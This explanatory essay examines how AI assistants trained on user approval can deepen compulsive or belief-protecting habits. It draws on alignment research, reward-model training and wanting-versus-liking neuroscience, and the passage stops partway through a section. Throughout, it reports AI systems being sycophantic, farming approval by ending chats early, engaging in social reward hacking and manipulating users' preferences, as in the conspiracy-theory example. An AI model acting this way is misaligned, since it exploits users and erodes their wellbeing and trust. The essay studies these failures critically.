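# How AI assistants that serve user approval should respond to compulsive and self-sealing states

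## Serving approval, and how approval can feed on itself

Developers shape AI assistants partly by what people approve of. Approval here means a user's favourable judgment of what an assistant does, shown by a rating, a request or continued use. Serving approval works well enough when the help doesn't change what the user wants, but sometimes it does. A person can come to ask for more of something they enjoy less, or to approve of whatever protects a belief from correction. How an assistant should respond in such cases is partly an engineering problem and partly an old ethical one, and work on it draws on neuroscience, addiction medicine and the philosophy of changing preferences.

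Suppose a user named Ruth starts chatting with an assistant for twenty minutes before bed and gives most of the conversations a thumbs-up. A month later, the chats run past one in the morning and she sleeps an hour less than before. She enjoys them a little less each week, but she still rates them highly and opens the app every night. She would have objected to this routine if someone had described it to her a month earlier. Judged by her ratings and usage, though, the assistant is serving her well.

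### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has stated the idea of serving approval most exactly. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the technical explanation website Arbital, he imagines an overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, Arthur picks the action *a* that maximizes E[r(*a*)], where r(*a*) is Hugh's considered rating, say from 0 to 1, and E averages over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating.

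Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents at once, and the imagined Hugh can spend a few hours on a choice that the real Hugh would have to make in a second.

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents with fixed goals, mostly because of what happens when a designer makes a mistake. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to keep that goal and hide the error from anyone who would fix it. An approval-directed agent has no such reason, because Hugh, its overseer, can approve corrections to its design like any other action. Christiano calls this avoiding lock-in. He also expects failures to be mundane. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the agent would make little effort, and someone would soon notice. A companion essay, Arbital's *Act based agents*, adds that an agent needs only a vague understanding of people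 to predict that they would rather answer a question than be manipulated. So an agent that starts out roughly right will keep asking questions, and its users can correct it.

Such an agent gives up foresight, because it acts only when the action looks good to both itself and its overseer. In chess, it plays the move that Hugh, the overseer, thinks is good, which may not be the good move.

Ruth's case challenges two assumptions in this argument. The first is that the overseer's values are stable. Christiano accepts that overseers will grow wiser, but he writes in the Arbital essay that "the overseer is not stable, but the overseer's values are." He does worry that very long reflection might alter a person's priorities, so he prefers to imagine a few hours at a desk. Ruth's priorities changed instead because of the assistant's earlier help. The second assumption is that somebody notices mistakes.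 Christiano makes an exception for an overseer who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. A person guarding a belief against correction does roughly that, though seldom deliberately.

### Three things called approval

Ruth's thumbs-up, her request for another story and her return the next night all count as approval, and a developer can log them without asking her anything. If a friend asked whether the chats were good for her, her answer might not match the log. She might say that she likes them but ought to stop earlier. Approval on reflection, which Christiano's definition requires, is the judgment she would give after thinking the matter over with relevant information, such as a month of her own sleep times. It can't be logged, so an assistant has to estimate it from what Ruth does and says, and philosophers dispute whether there is always one such judgment to estimate.

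Clicks on feedback buttons are weak evidence of approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart reactions that people leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly, so a heart may mean little more than goodbye. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that developers can't tell from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down which aspect of an answer prompted it.

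Continued use is even harder to interpret. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. They treat that link as a sign of long-term satisfaction, which it probably is for many users, but for Ruth, coming back every night is the symptom.

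### How ratings enter training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on general data, fine-tunes it on examples of good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores depend partly on whether users like a response, and also on whether it is correct, helpful and safe.

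People cannot score every response, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that Meta used for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's recorded choices. The result looks much like Christiano's agent, which also predicts ratings and favours the best-rated action, but people make the recorded choices quickly, without the hours of consideration that Christiano's agent assumes.

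Those choices often come from paid annotators, but developers also use users' own reactions in other ways. At Meta, annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and their rankings supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues found that signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They used two of these signals, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes, only to help select training examples. The goal was still engagement, and seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after launch raised it. The best result was a 19.4% rise in how much active users engaged. Each trial lasted seven days, and Ruth's first week would have looked like a success to anyone, including Ruth.

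Han and colleagues went further and made hearts part of the reward. They trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a response would earn a heart, and in their most aggressive version gave that prediction a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live trial, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, while helpfulness fell by 16% on the team's own measure. The model also began ending conversations when there was no reason to, because farewells had drawn hearts in the past. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.72%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses closest to Ruth's.

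OpenAI met a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it agreed with users or flattered them even when that made its answers less accurate or its advice worse. OpenAI believes that this change and several others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users who tried it liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

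Users' ratings still reach training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and allows the company to train on chats that users report with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) allows training on ChatGPT interactions, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if people who have opted out send feedback on a chat, the whole conversation can be used for training. Neither company's summary gives the weight of a rating, so an outsider cannot tell whether Ruth's thumbs-ups shape the next model a lot or hardly at all.

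### When approval strengthens itself

In a self-reinforcing reward state, getting something a person approves of strengthens their approval of getting more of it, even if they don't enjoy it and it does no good. Two kinds cause problems for an assistant.

In a compulsive state, a person keeps wanting something even though the pleasure is fading, it harms them or they wish to stop. Wanting here means the motivational pull toward a reward, which neuroscientists can separate from the pleasure of getting it. For example, someone in bed checks a news feed for the fortieth time that day, finds nothing new, feels slightly worse and checks again. Ruth is in a compulsive state, or close to one.

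In a self-sealing state, the person approves of what protects a belief or attachment and rejects what could correct it. For example, a man decides that a colleague is plotting against him. He warms to the friends who agree and stops calling the one who asks for evidence, and before long everyone he talks to agrees. Pleasure need not fade in such a state and may even grow. Compulsive and self-sealing states can also occur together. Suppose Ruth began asking the assistant to confirm that adults need very little sleep, and gave a thumbs-down to every reply that disagreed. She would then be using her ratings to protect a belief that protects her habit.

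The loop itself is harmless. A woman who takes up the cello may dislike the first few months, then play more as she improves, and come to want to play even more. She meets the general definition because getting what she approves of strengthens her approval. But her enjoyment grows along with her desire to play, she can skip a week when work is busy, and she pays a teacher to correct her bowing. Her younger self might have found her interest in the cello absurd, which suggests that an earlier self's objection is not enough to show that a loop is harmful.

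A designer therefore gains little by looking for approval that rises with use, since the cellist and Ruth would both show it. They differ in how much they enjoy the activity, what they give up for it, whether they could stop and how they take correction. Ratings record almost none of this. An assistant can draw on the time of night, the length of the chat and whatever Ruth chooses to mention.

### The dilemma, and socioaffective alignment

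If the assistant keeps doing what Ruth approves of tonight, it reinforces the state, and tomorrow her approval will be a little stronger but no better informed. If it instead cuts the chat short over her protests, it paternalistically overrides an adult's decision about her own evening on thin evidence. It could easily be wrong, since the same log might belong to a night-shift nurse on leave, or to a widower for whom the late chat is the best hour of the day.

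Christiano's definition leaves open which Ruth is the overseer. The Arbital essay includes a version that learns from examples, in which each approval carries a time index and the agent maximizes approval as of the current step. That agent would follow Ruth's approval tonight. Christiano stresses that it would make no effort to manipulate her judgments, but her approval can drift without manipulation. Approval on reflection might differ. After a few hours with her sleep record in front of her, Ruth might agree with what she thought a month ago, or she might want the chats just as much as before.

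Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) examine this instability in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They divide conventional alignment into a reward function, the human goals that a system should learn, and a reward signal, the feedback by which people judge whether it has learned them. They argue that a lasting relationship with an assistant shapes both the person's goals and the perceptions behind the feedback, so the goals change while the system is learning them. Researchers have usually assumed that the goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of the system. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

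Kirk and colleagues describe a failure they call social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In the social version, a system uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, and gains longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Kirk and colleagues suspect that the unintended cases are the most worrying. Their opening example is a blogger who chatted with a language model nonstop for hours and, without meaning to, began to feel addicted and fell in love with it. This is one person's account, and the research available when they wrote consisted largely of single-session experiments, which could not detect a change that takes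 a month.

Kirk and colleagues present Ruth's problem as three conflicts within one person. Should an assistant cater to her immediate preferences, or challenge them where that would benefit her later? How can her choices remain her own when the relationship keeps reshaping what she prefers? How should she weigh the comfort of an AI companion against her need for other people? The researchers connect these questions to competence, autonomy and relatedness, which one school of psychology regards as basic human needs. They also ask how to weigh present against long-term well-being, but they don't propose a discount rate.

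Their practical suggestions are modest. Designers could add small obstacles that discourage reliance on the assistant, so that people don't lose their own abilities. An assistant could also offer relevant information and sound arguments for changing a habit, such as evidence-based health advice, if the user seeks it, which Ruth has not done.

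## Wanting something without liking it

Ruth enjoys her late chats less than she did a month ago, but she still opens the app every night. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued for more than thirty years that the brain produces wanting and liking by partly separate means, which could explain why she keeps going back. Liking is the pleasure felt when a reward arrives. Wanting, which they call incentive salience, is the attractiveness the brain gives to a reward or to a cue that predicts one, such as the smell of bread or the sound of a notification.

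Wanting in this sense is a pull triggered by a cue, and it can arise without reasoning, or even against it. A considered desire is different. A woman who books a dental appointment wants to go because she has thought about her teeth, but the sight of the dentist's door doesn't draw her in.

### Reading pleasure from a face

The amount a rat eats is a poor measure of how much it likes the food, because eating also depends on how much the rat wants it. Berridge and other researchers therefore put a taste directly into the rat's mouth through a small tube, film its face and score the reactions in slow motion. After sugar, rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws. After something bitter, they gape and shake their heads. Human babies, monkeys and apes make similar faces. Because the rat does nothing to obtain the taste, its reaction can show liking separately from wanting.

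*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) described rats that had lost up to 99% of their dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two main regions of the brain's reward circuits. Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them. The rats in the study still showed normal facial reactions of pleasure to sugar and disgust to bitter quinine. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a sedative that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their pleasure reactions. These last two results make it hard to dismiss the facial reactions as a fixed reflex. The findings were evidence against the view that dopamine produces pleasure, which most neuroscientists, including Berridge and Robinson, held when this work began.

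Raising dopamine makes rats seek out and eat more food, but their facial expressions show no extra enjoyment. Opioids and some other brain chemicals intensify liking when they act on certain small brain regions, and they also make animals eat more. So wanting can increase without liking, although more liking tends to come with more wanting.

Wanting can even attach to something painful. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment with a rod that gave rats mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two touches. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region that feeds into the wanting circuits, during some rats' encounters with the rod. Those rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the stimulation didn't make the shocks pleasant.

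### How repeated use sensitizes wanting

Berridge and Robinson applied the distinction to addiction in 1993. Addictive drugs activate the dopamine system, and according to their incentive-sensitization theory, repeated use with breaks in between makes that system more reactive in vulnerable people, a change called sensitization. Because dopamine drives wanting, the person then wants the drug more whenever a drug cue appears, though they enjoy it no more than before. Sensitization can last for years after the last dose, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

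The heightened wanting comes in bursts that depend on cues, places and moods. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Stress or excitement can intensify the wanting that a cue triggers.

Most people who try a drug never reach this state. In the figures that Robinson and Berridge cite, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of patients given opioids for pain develop problematic use. Genes, stress and past trauma affect who becomes sensitized.

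The theory does not require pleasure to fall. Many people think it does, and Robinson and Berridge accept that this is partly their fault, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. In one ten-year study, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Ruth's fading enjoyment is a useful clue, but another user could be compulsive and still honestly give every chat the top rating.

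Critics have disputed how widely the theory applies. Some pointed out that rats with access to cocaine for six or more hours a day showed no sensitization. Later experiments found sensitization thirty days after the drug stopped; short-term tolerance had apparently hidden it until then. Others argue that the theory does not cover opioid addiction because opioid use does not depend on dopamine the way stimulant use does. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

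### The salt experiment

Perhaps wanting is a memory of past pleasure that has outlived the pleasure itself. On that view, a cue that has only ever predicted something disgusting should never attract anyone. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with twelve rats. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, not Terry.)

Whenever a particular metal lever slid into a rat's cage and its own sound played, a pulse of water about three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth. A different lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

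The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, which laboratory rats don't normally experience. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no salt. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they kept ignoring the lever that predicted nothing. Days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water since the test day.

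So past reward doesn't limit present wanting. The rats had no good memory of that salt water. They knew only that the lever meant salt, and their brains combined that knowledge with the body's present need. The lever itself seems to matter. In earlier experiments by other researchers, rats with the same salt hunger didn't work for salt when they had to rely on their memory of how good it had been, and started working for it only after tasting it again.

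Wanting and liking rose together in this experiment, so it doesn't separate the two, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Over 80% of the rats also made pleasure faces toward the end of the lever's appearance. When the researchers finally let them taste the salt water, pleasure reactions were forty times as frequent as on any earlier day. The researchers extend the result to addiction by analogy: if a change in the brain's state can make a disgusting cue attractive, it could make a pleasant one overwhelming.

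### A model of the moment of the cue

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this idea into an equation. They began with the usual account of how an animal learns what a cue is worth:

V(s_t) = r_t + γV(s_{t+1})

Here s_t is the present situation, including the cue, and r_t is its reward. V(s_{t+1}) is the value of the next situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal learns V gradually by correcting its predictions each time a reward turns out better or worse than expected.

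Zhang and colleagues added a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body and brain, such as hunger, intoxication or sensitization. If W is the wanting that a cue triggers, the most common form of their model is:

W(s_t) = κr_t + γV(s_{t+1})

When κ is 1, wanting equals the learned value. Hunger or sensitization raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt increases the wanting triggered by salt cues but not by sugar cues. These changes in κ don't alter the learned values r and V.

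Suppose a notification offers Ruth a chat that would give her 2 units of pleasure and nothing of value afterwards, while going to sleep has a pull of 4. On a calm evening κ is 1, so the notification has a pull of 2 and she goes to bed. After a bad day κ is 3, so the pull is 3 × 2 = 6 and she opens the app. Her wanting has tripled, but the chat still gives her 2 units of pleasure, and if asked beforehand how good it would be, she could have said "about as good as usual". A developer who judged the chat by her choice would conclude that it was worth more than 4 to her, over twice what she got. The numbers are invented, and a developer cannot read κ from a log.

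Multiplication can't explain the salt experiment, because multiplying a negative value by a positive κ leaves it negative. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and κ is 5, the product is −6.5, so the lever should repel the rats even more. For such reversals, Zhang and colleagues replace κr_t with r_t + log κ. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the result is about +0.3 and the lever becomes mildly attractive.

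The model also makes a prediction that can separate wanting from liking. Since κ changes only the immediate reward, it should strengthen the last cue before a reward more than an earlier one. Suppose two cues in a row precede sugar worth 2, and γ is 0.9. Raising κ from 1 to 3 raises the second cue's value from 2 to 6, while the first cue's value stays at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Berridge's laboratory ran this test, recording neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region through which reward signals pass. Normally the neurons responded most to the first cue, which carried the most information. After a dose of amphetamine, or in rats sensitized by earlier binges, responses shifted toward the second cue, starting the first time it appeared. Responses to the sugar itself did not change. In related experiments, amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward circuit, made rats press a lever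 in bursts while a cue for sugar was present. The bursts faded when the cue went away, even though the drug was still active.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence and the model. The neuron experiment assumes that the most informative cue and the most wanted cue are different, and in the salt test, wanting overlaps with liking, as already described. A brain that planned ahead and recalculated the value of salt could also explain the salt result. They reply that such a planner would have little reason to drop its goal the moment a cue disappeared, as the rats in the amphetamine experiments did. The model doesn't predict which of several competing appetites will prevail, and it provides no independent way to measure κ in a person using a phone.

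### Evidence in people

The most striking human evidence comes from drug use and Parkinson's disease. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and patients can be apathetic about food yet still rate chocolate milk as pleasant as other people do. By contrast, some patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges to gamble, shop or binge on food. Others crave more of their dopamine medication than doctors prescribe, without liking it more than other patients do.

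Results from healthy volunteers are less clear. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 people a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handgrip to improve their chances of getting chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, while electrodes recorded their facial muscle activity. For milk, the average effort score was 80 on placebo, 75 on the dopamine blocker and 74 on the opioid blocker. Only the opioid blocker seemed to weaken the smiling response to rewards that people liked, and that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither drug reduced effort for the strokes, so findings about food may not apply to social rewards such as a chat.

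Neither drug changed the volunteers' own ratings of wanting or liking, so Korb and colleagues would have missed the effects if they had relied on questionnaires. Ratings do sometimes differ, however. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, the same opioid blocker lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted everyday items such as candles and batteries. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, depressed participants who saw pictures of food rated their wanting, but not their liking, lower than other people did.

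*Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans* (Pool, 2016) found that human experiments contradict one another, and attributed much of the contradiction to how they measured wanting and liking. Many studies measured wanting much as others measured liking. A question such as "How much do you want this?" prompts people to imagine how pleasant the thing will be. *Multicomponential affective processes modulating food-seeking behaviors* (Stussi and Pool, 2022) calls this expected pleasantness, a prediction that people build from memories of past enjoyment. It differs from both the desire a cue triggers and the pleasure felt in the moment. Ruth's ratings may be high partly because she remembers her first week.

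Measuring effort can help separate wanting from liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes a study in which heterosexual men rated beautiful male and female faces as equally attractive, but pressed keys more to keep the female faces on the screen.

Researchers still dispute whether people who have taken no drug can want something without liking it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* gives the sceptical view that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. Robinson and Berridge first proposed their theory only for drugs. They now think that some people become sensitized through gambling, food or sex alone, because brain scans of people with these compulsions show unusually strong reactions to the relevant cues. Such scans can't show whether the strong reaction caused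 the compulsion or resulted from it. Researchers have begun to look for wanting without liking in chatbot users too, for instance in a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, but most of the human evidence still concerns food and drugs.

### Relief, habit and choice

Other theories of addiction explain persistent use without a special process of wanting, and each would describe Ruth differently.

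For much of the twentieth century, the leading explanation of addiction was that people take drugs to relieve withdrawal. A drug produces pleasure, the brain counters it with an unpleasant reaction, and that reaction grows with use until the person takes the drug mainly to escape it. On this account, Ruth would be opening the app because an evening without it has become miserable. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress. But if distress were the main cause, they argue, relieving it would end the addiction, yet people often relapse after detoxification, sometimes months or years later. Cocaine is also addictive, although its withdrawal can be fairly mild and short. Robinson and Berridge suggest that withdrawal may also increase wanting for the drug, much as hunger does for food.

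Habit theorists argue that repeated use makes the behaviour automatic. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that he had just eaten an apple to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking as he spoke. Ruth might open the app just as automatically when she puts down her toothbrush. But Guthrie smoked only because he didn't notice, and Robinson and Berridge doubt that inattention can explain why someone would spend a day raising money, finding a dealer and negotiating a price. Some habit theorists now say that addictive habits have a special "must do" quality, which Robinson and Berridge consider motivation under another name.

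A third group holds that addiction is a matter of choice. People with addictions respond to incentives and often choose when to use, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge accept this evidence, but reply that an urge can be compulsive without being irresistible, because it acts on the choice itself. A starving person can refuse food once or several times, but few could refuse it every time. If Ruth leaves the app alone while her sister is visiting, that shows she can respond to circumstances, but it is weak evidence of how strong a pull she feels on an ordinary night.

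These replies come from the theory's founders, who were reviewing their own work. Their case against withdrawal as a complete explanation is strong, since relapse after long abstinence is common. Their case against habit is stronger for a heroin user than for Ruth, who needs only one tap to get what she wants. They also concede that pleasure, distress or company may fully explain many people's drug use, and that poor self-control contributes to addiction. An assistant should be just as cautious, because loneliness, routine and sensitized wanting could all produce the same log.

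### What the common signals measure

Return visits tend to reflect wanting more than liking, because coming back is a kind of approach. Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, built a model on the records of more than three million video-game players and treated the amount and frequency of play as signs of wanting. They left liking out because it is hard to measure outside a laboratory. According to *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, such measures mix motivation with behaviour, so a researcher who defines wanting by use can't then use wanting to explain that behaviour.

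How often someone returns may reveal more about wanting than how long they stay. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, social network users who reacted more strongly to the networks' logos checked the networks more often (a correlation of 0.21) and reported more wanting, but did not report more liking or spend more time there. Liking better predicted time spent. The correlations are weak, and wanting and liking correlated with each other at 0.38, so a developer could use this pattern to compare large groups but not to diagnose an individual such as Ruth.

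Requests also tend to reflect wanting more than liking, since people make them before the reward and often with a cue in view. If the model of Zhang and colleagues is right, a request for one more story made at midnight, with the chat open, reflects more of this pull than the same request made at lunch for that evening. But requests also reflect expected enjoyment and practical need, and someone who asks for help with a tax form probably feels no pull at all.

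Ratings given after use tend to reflect liking more than wanting, because the person has just had the experience. But they are still self-reports, and Ruth's ratings have stayed high while her enjoyment has fallen.

Wanting or liking something is different from endorsing it. Ruth could feel drawn to the chat, enjoy every minute and still wish she didn't want it. Philosophers call a wish about one's own wants a second-order desire. A man recovering from a knee operation may feel no pull toward his exercises and dislike doing them, but still be glad that his assistant keeps reminding him.

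## How optimizing approval can create the wants it satisfies

Return visits and requests partly reflect how much people want something, so a system that maximizes them can score well by making people want more. This can happen without anyone intending it. The system may treat a craving as a preference, plan for a time when the user is easier to please, or repeat whatever earned good ratings in training.

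### Mistaking a craving for a preference

AI alignment researchers have argued over a toy model in which an AI decides whether to force heroin on someone. The AI aims to do what the person prefers. It treats those preferences as fixed and can learn them by watching whether, and how strongly, the person seeks or avoids heroin afterward.

The AI can force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and the score for each option depends on the person's preference. If the person strongly dislikes heroin, forcing it on them scores −2 and leaving them alone scores 2. For a mild dislike the scores are −1 and 1, and for a strong liking they are 2 and −2. The AI also considers conditional preferences, such as that the person might strongly prefer heroin once someone has forced it on them but mildly prefer to avoid it otherwise. There are 25 possibilities in all.

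At first the AI knows almost nothing about people, except that they tend to think heroin is bad. It puts a 45% probability on strong dislike and 45% on mild dislike. Suppose the other 10% all went to strong liking, which is the worst case. Forcing heroin would then be worth

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

and leaving the person alone would be worth 1.15. Since part of that 10% belongs to less extreme possibilities, the real values are below −1.15 and above 1.15. The ignorant AI leaves the person alone.

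The AI then learns that someone forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, while someone left alone will mildly avoid it. It assumes that people act rationally on their preferences, so the conditional preference just described is the only one of the 25 possibilities that fits both facts. Under that preference, forcing heroin scores 2 and leaving the person alone scores 1, so the AI forces the heroin.

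The AI goes wrong because its predictions about behaviour are now perfect. Before it knew how addicts behave, its guess that heroin is bad protected the person. It dropped that guess once it learned exactly how addicts behave, because it took craving as proof of preference. More observation can't correct this assumption, since a complicated enough preference can fit anything a person does. A designer would have to supply a different assumption, for instance that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, whatever they preferred before. Craving would then be no evidence of preference, so the AI would again conclude that the person most likely mildly dislikes heroin, and forcing it on them would score below zero.

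Some critics replied that the person in this story isn't irrational. Avoiding heroin until you are addicted and seeking it afterwards is reasonable, and heroin might as well have replaced the person with someone who has different preferences. One critic imagined a drug that does nothing except cure its own withdrawal symptoms, so that only people who have already taken it gain from a dose. The model's defender answered that "the drug changed her preferences" and "she always had a conditional preference" predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can decide between them. The same mathematics can also describe a case nobody objects to, such as a person who looks for another sock after the AI hands them one.

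A more damaging objection concerns the scores of 2 and 1. The person never chose whether the AI would force heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how life on heroin compares with life without it. If everything after the injection scored 1,000 points lower, the addict would still seek the next dose just as desperately. That desperation might even reflect how miserable it is to go without. An addict might also demand twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, which would make them harder to satisfy.

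This objection seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the model. The AI goes wrong only if its designer also lets it treat how strongly someone seeks something as a measure of how much they benefit from it. But companies do something similar when they treat heavy use as a sign of value. For example, a system could learn that people who chat past midnight soon come back every night, and infer that Ruth had always been someone who would love late chats once she tried them.

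### Planning for a user who is easier to please

The AI in the heroin model changes people's preferences without modeling that effect, but a system that plans ahead can change them because doing so raises its score.

Engineers usually describe such planning as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They add the user's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers anything that affects the user's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule becomes

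T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

which gives the probability of the next situation s and the next cognitive state θ, given the present ones and the AI's action a. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can earn a high score from a user in one state and a low score from the same user in another.

The paper's main example is a man named Bob. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state.

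Suppose the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, and doing nothing scores 0. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives the AI a total reward of −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore do it, although Bob would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

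An objective like this has an influence incentive, meaning that changing the user's preferences is part of the best way to score well. Carroll and colleagues say the incentive exists if every best plan makes the user's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the AI had always done nothing. By this definition, a good cello teacher has an influence incentive too. The researchers point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the change is welcome, so the mathematics alone can't show that Bob has come to harm.

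Making the AI short-sighted seems to fix Bob's case, since with a horizon of one step it would leave him alone. A short horizon also rules out slow campaigns, because a system can't discover during training a strategy that takes longer than its horizon. And when influence lowers reward at first, a short horizon leaves no time to make up the loss.

Long horizons are risky for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple case in which the user has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed user would give a higher average score in the long run than the unchanged user ever could, then a system with a long enough horizon has an influence incentive, because the repeated gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss from making the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system loses 100 points to complaints when it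 changes Ruth's habits and then gains one extra point a night. It would change her habits if it planned a year ahead, but not if it planned only a month ahead.

But some influence raises a system's score immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can offer clickbait, which gets more clicks now but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that considers only the next step always chooses clickbait. A system that plans further ahead avoids it, because disillusioned users lower its later scores. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

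A longer horizon helps when the harm eventually lowers the score, as when clickbait users click less. It doesn't help with Bob, who never complains because the harm consists in his coming to approve. Ruth's case depends on what the developer counts. If the score is her enjoyment, it will fall within a month, and a system that looks that far ahead will detect the decline. If the score is her return visits, the late chats will score higher every week. No choice of horizon settles whether the earlier or the later Ruth should do the scoring.

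### Training on thumbs-up

A system can encourage harmful wants without planning ahead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small language model on ratings from simulated users, mostly with a horizon of only one or two turns.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. It held many conversations with users played by other language models, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the updated model. This method finds new behaviour only when the model happens to produce a reply that scores well, but harmful behaviour still appeared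 within a few rounds.

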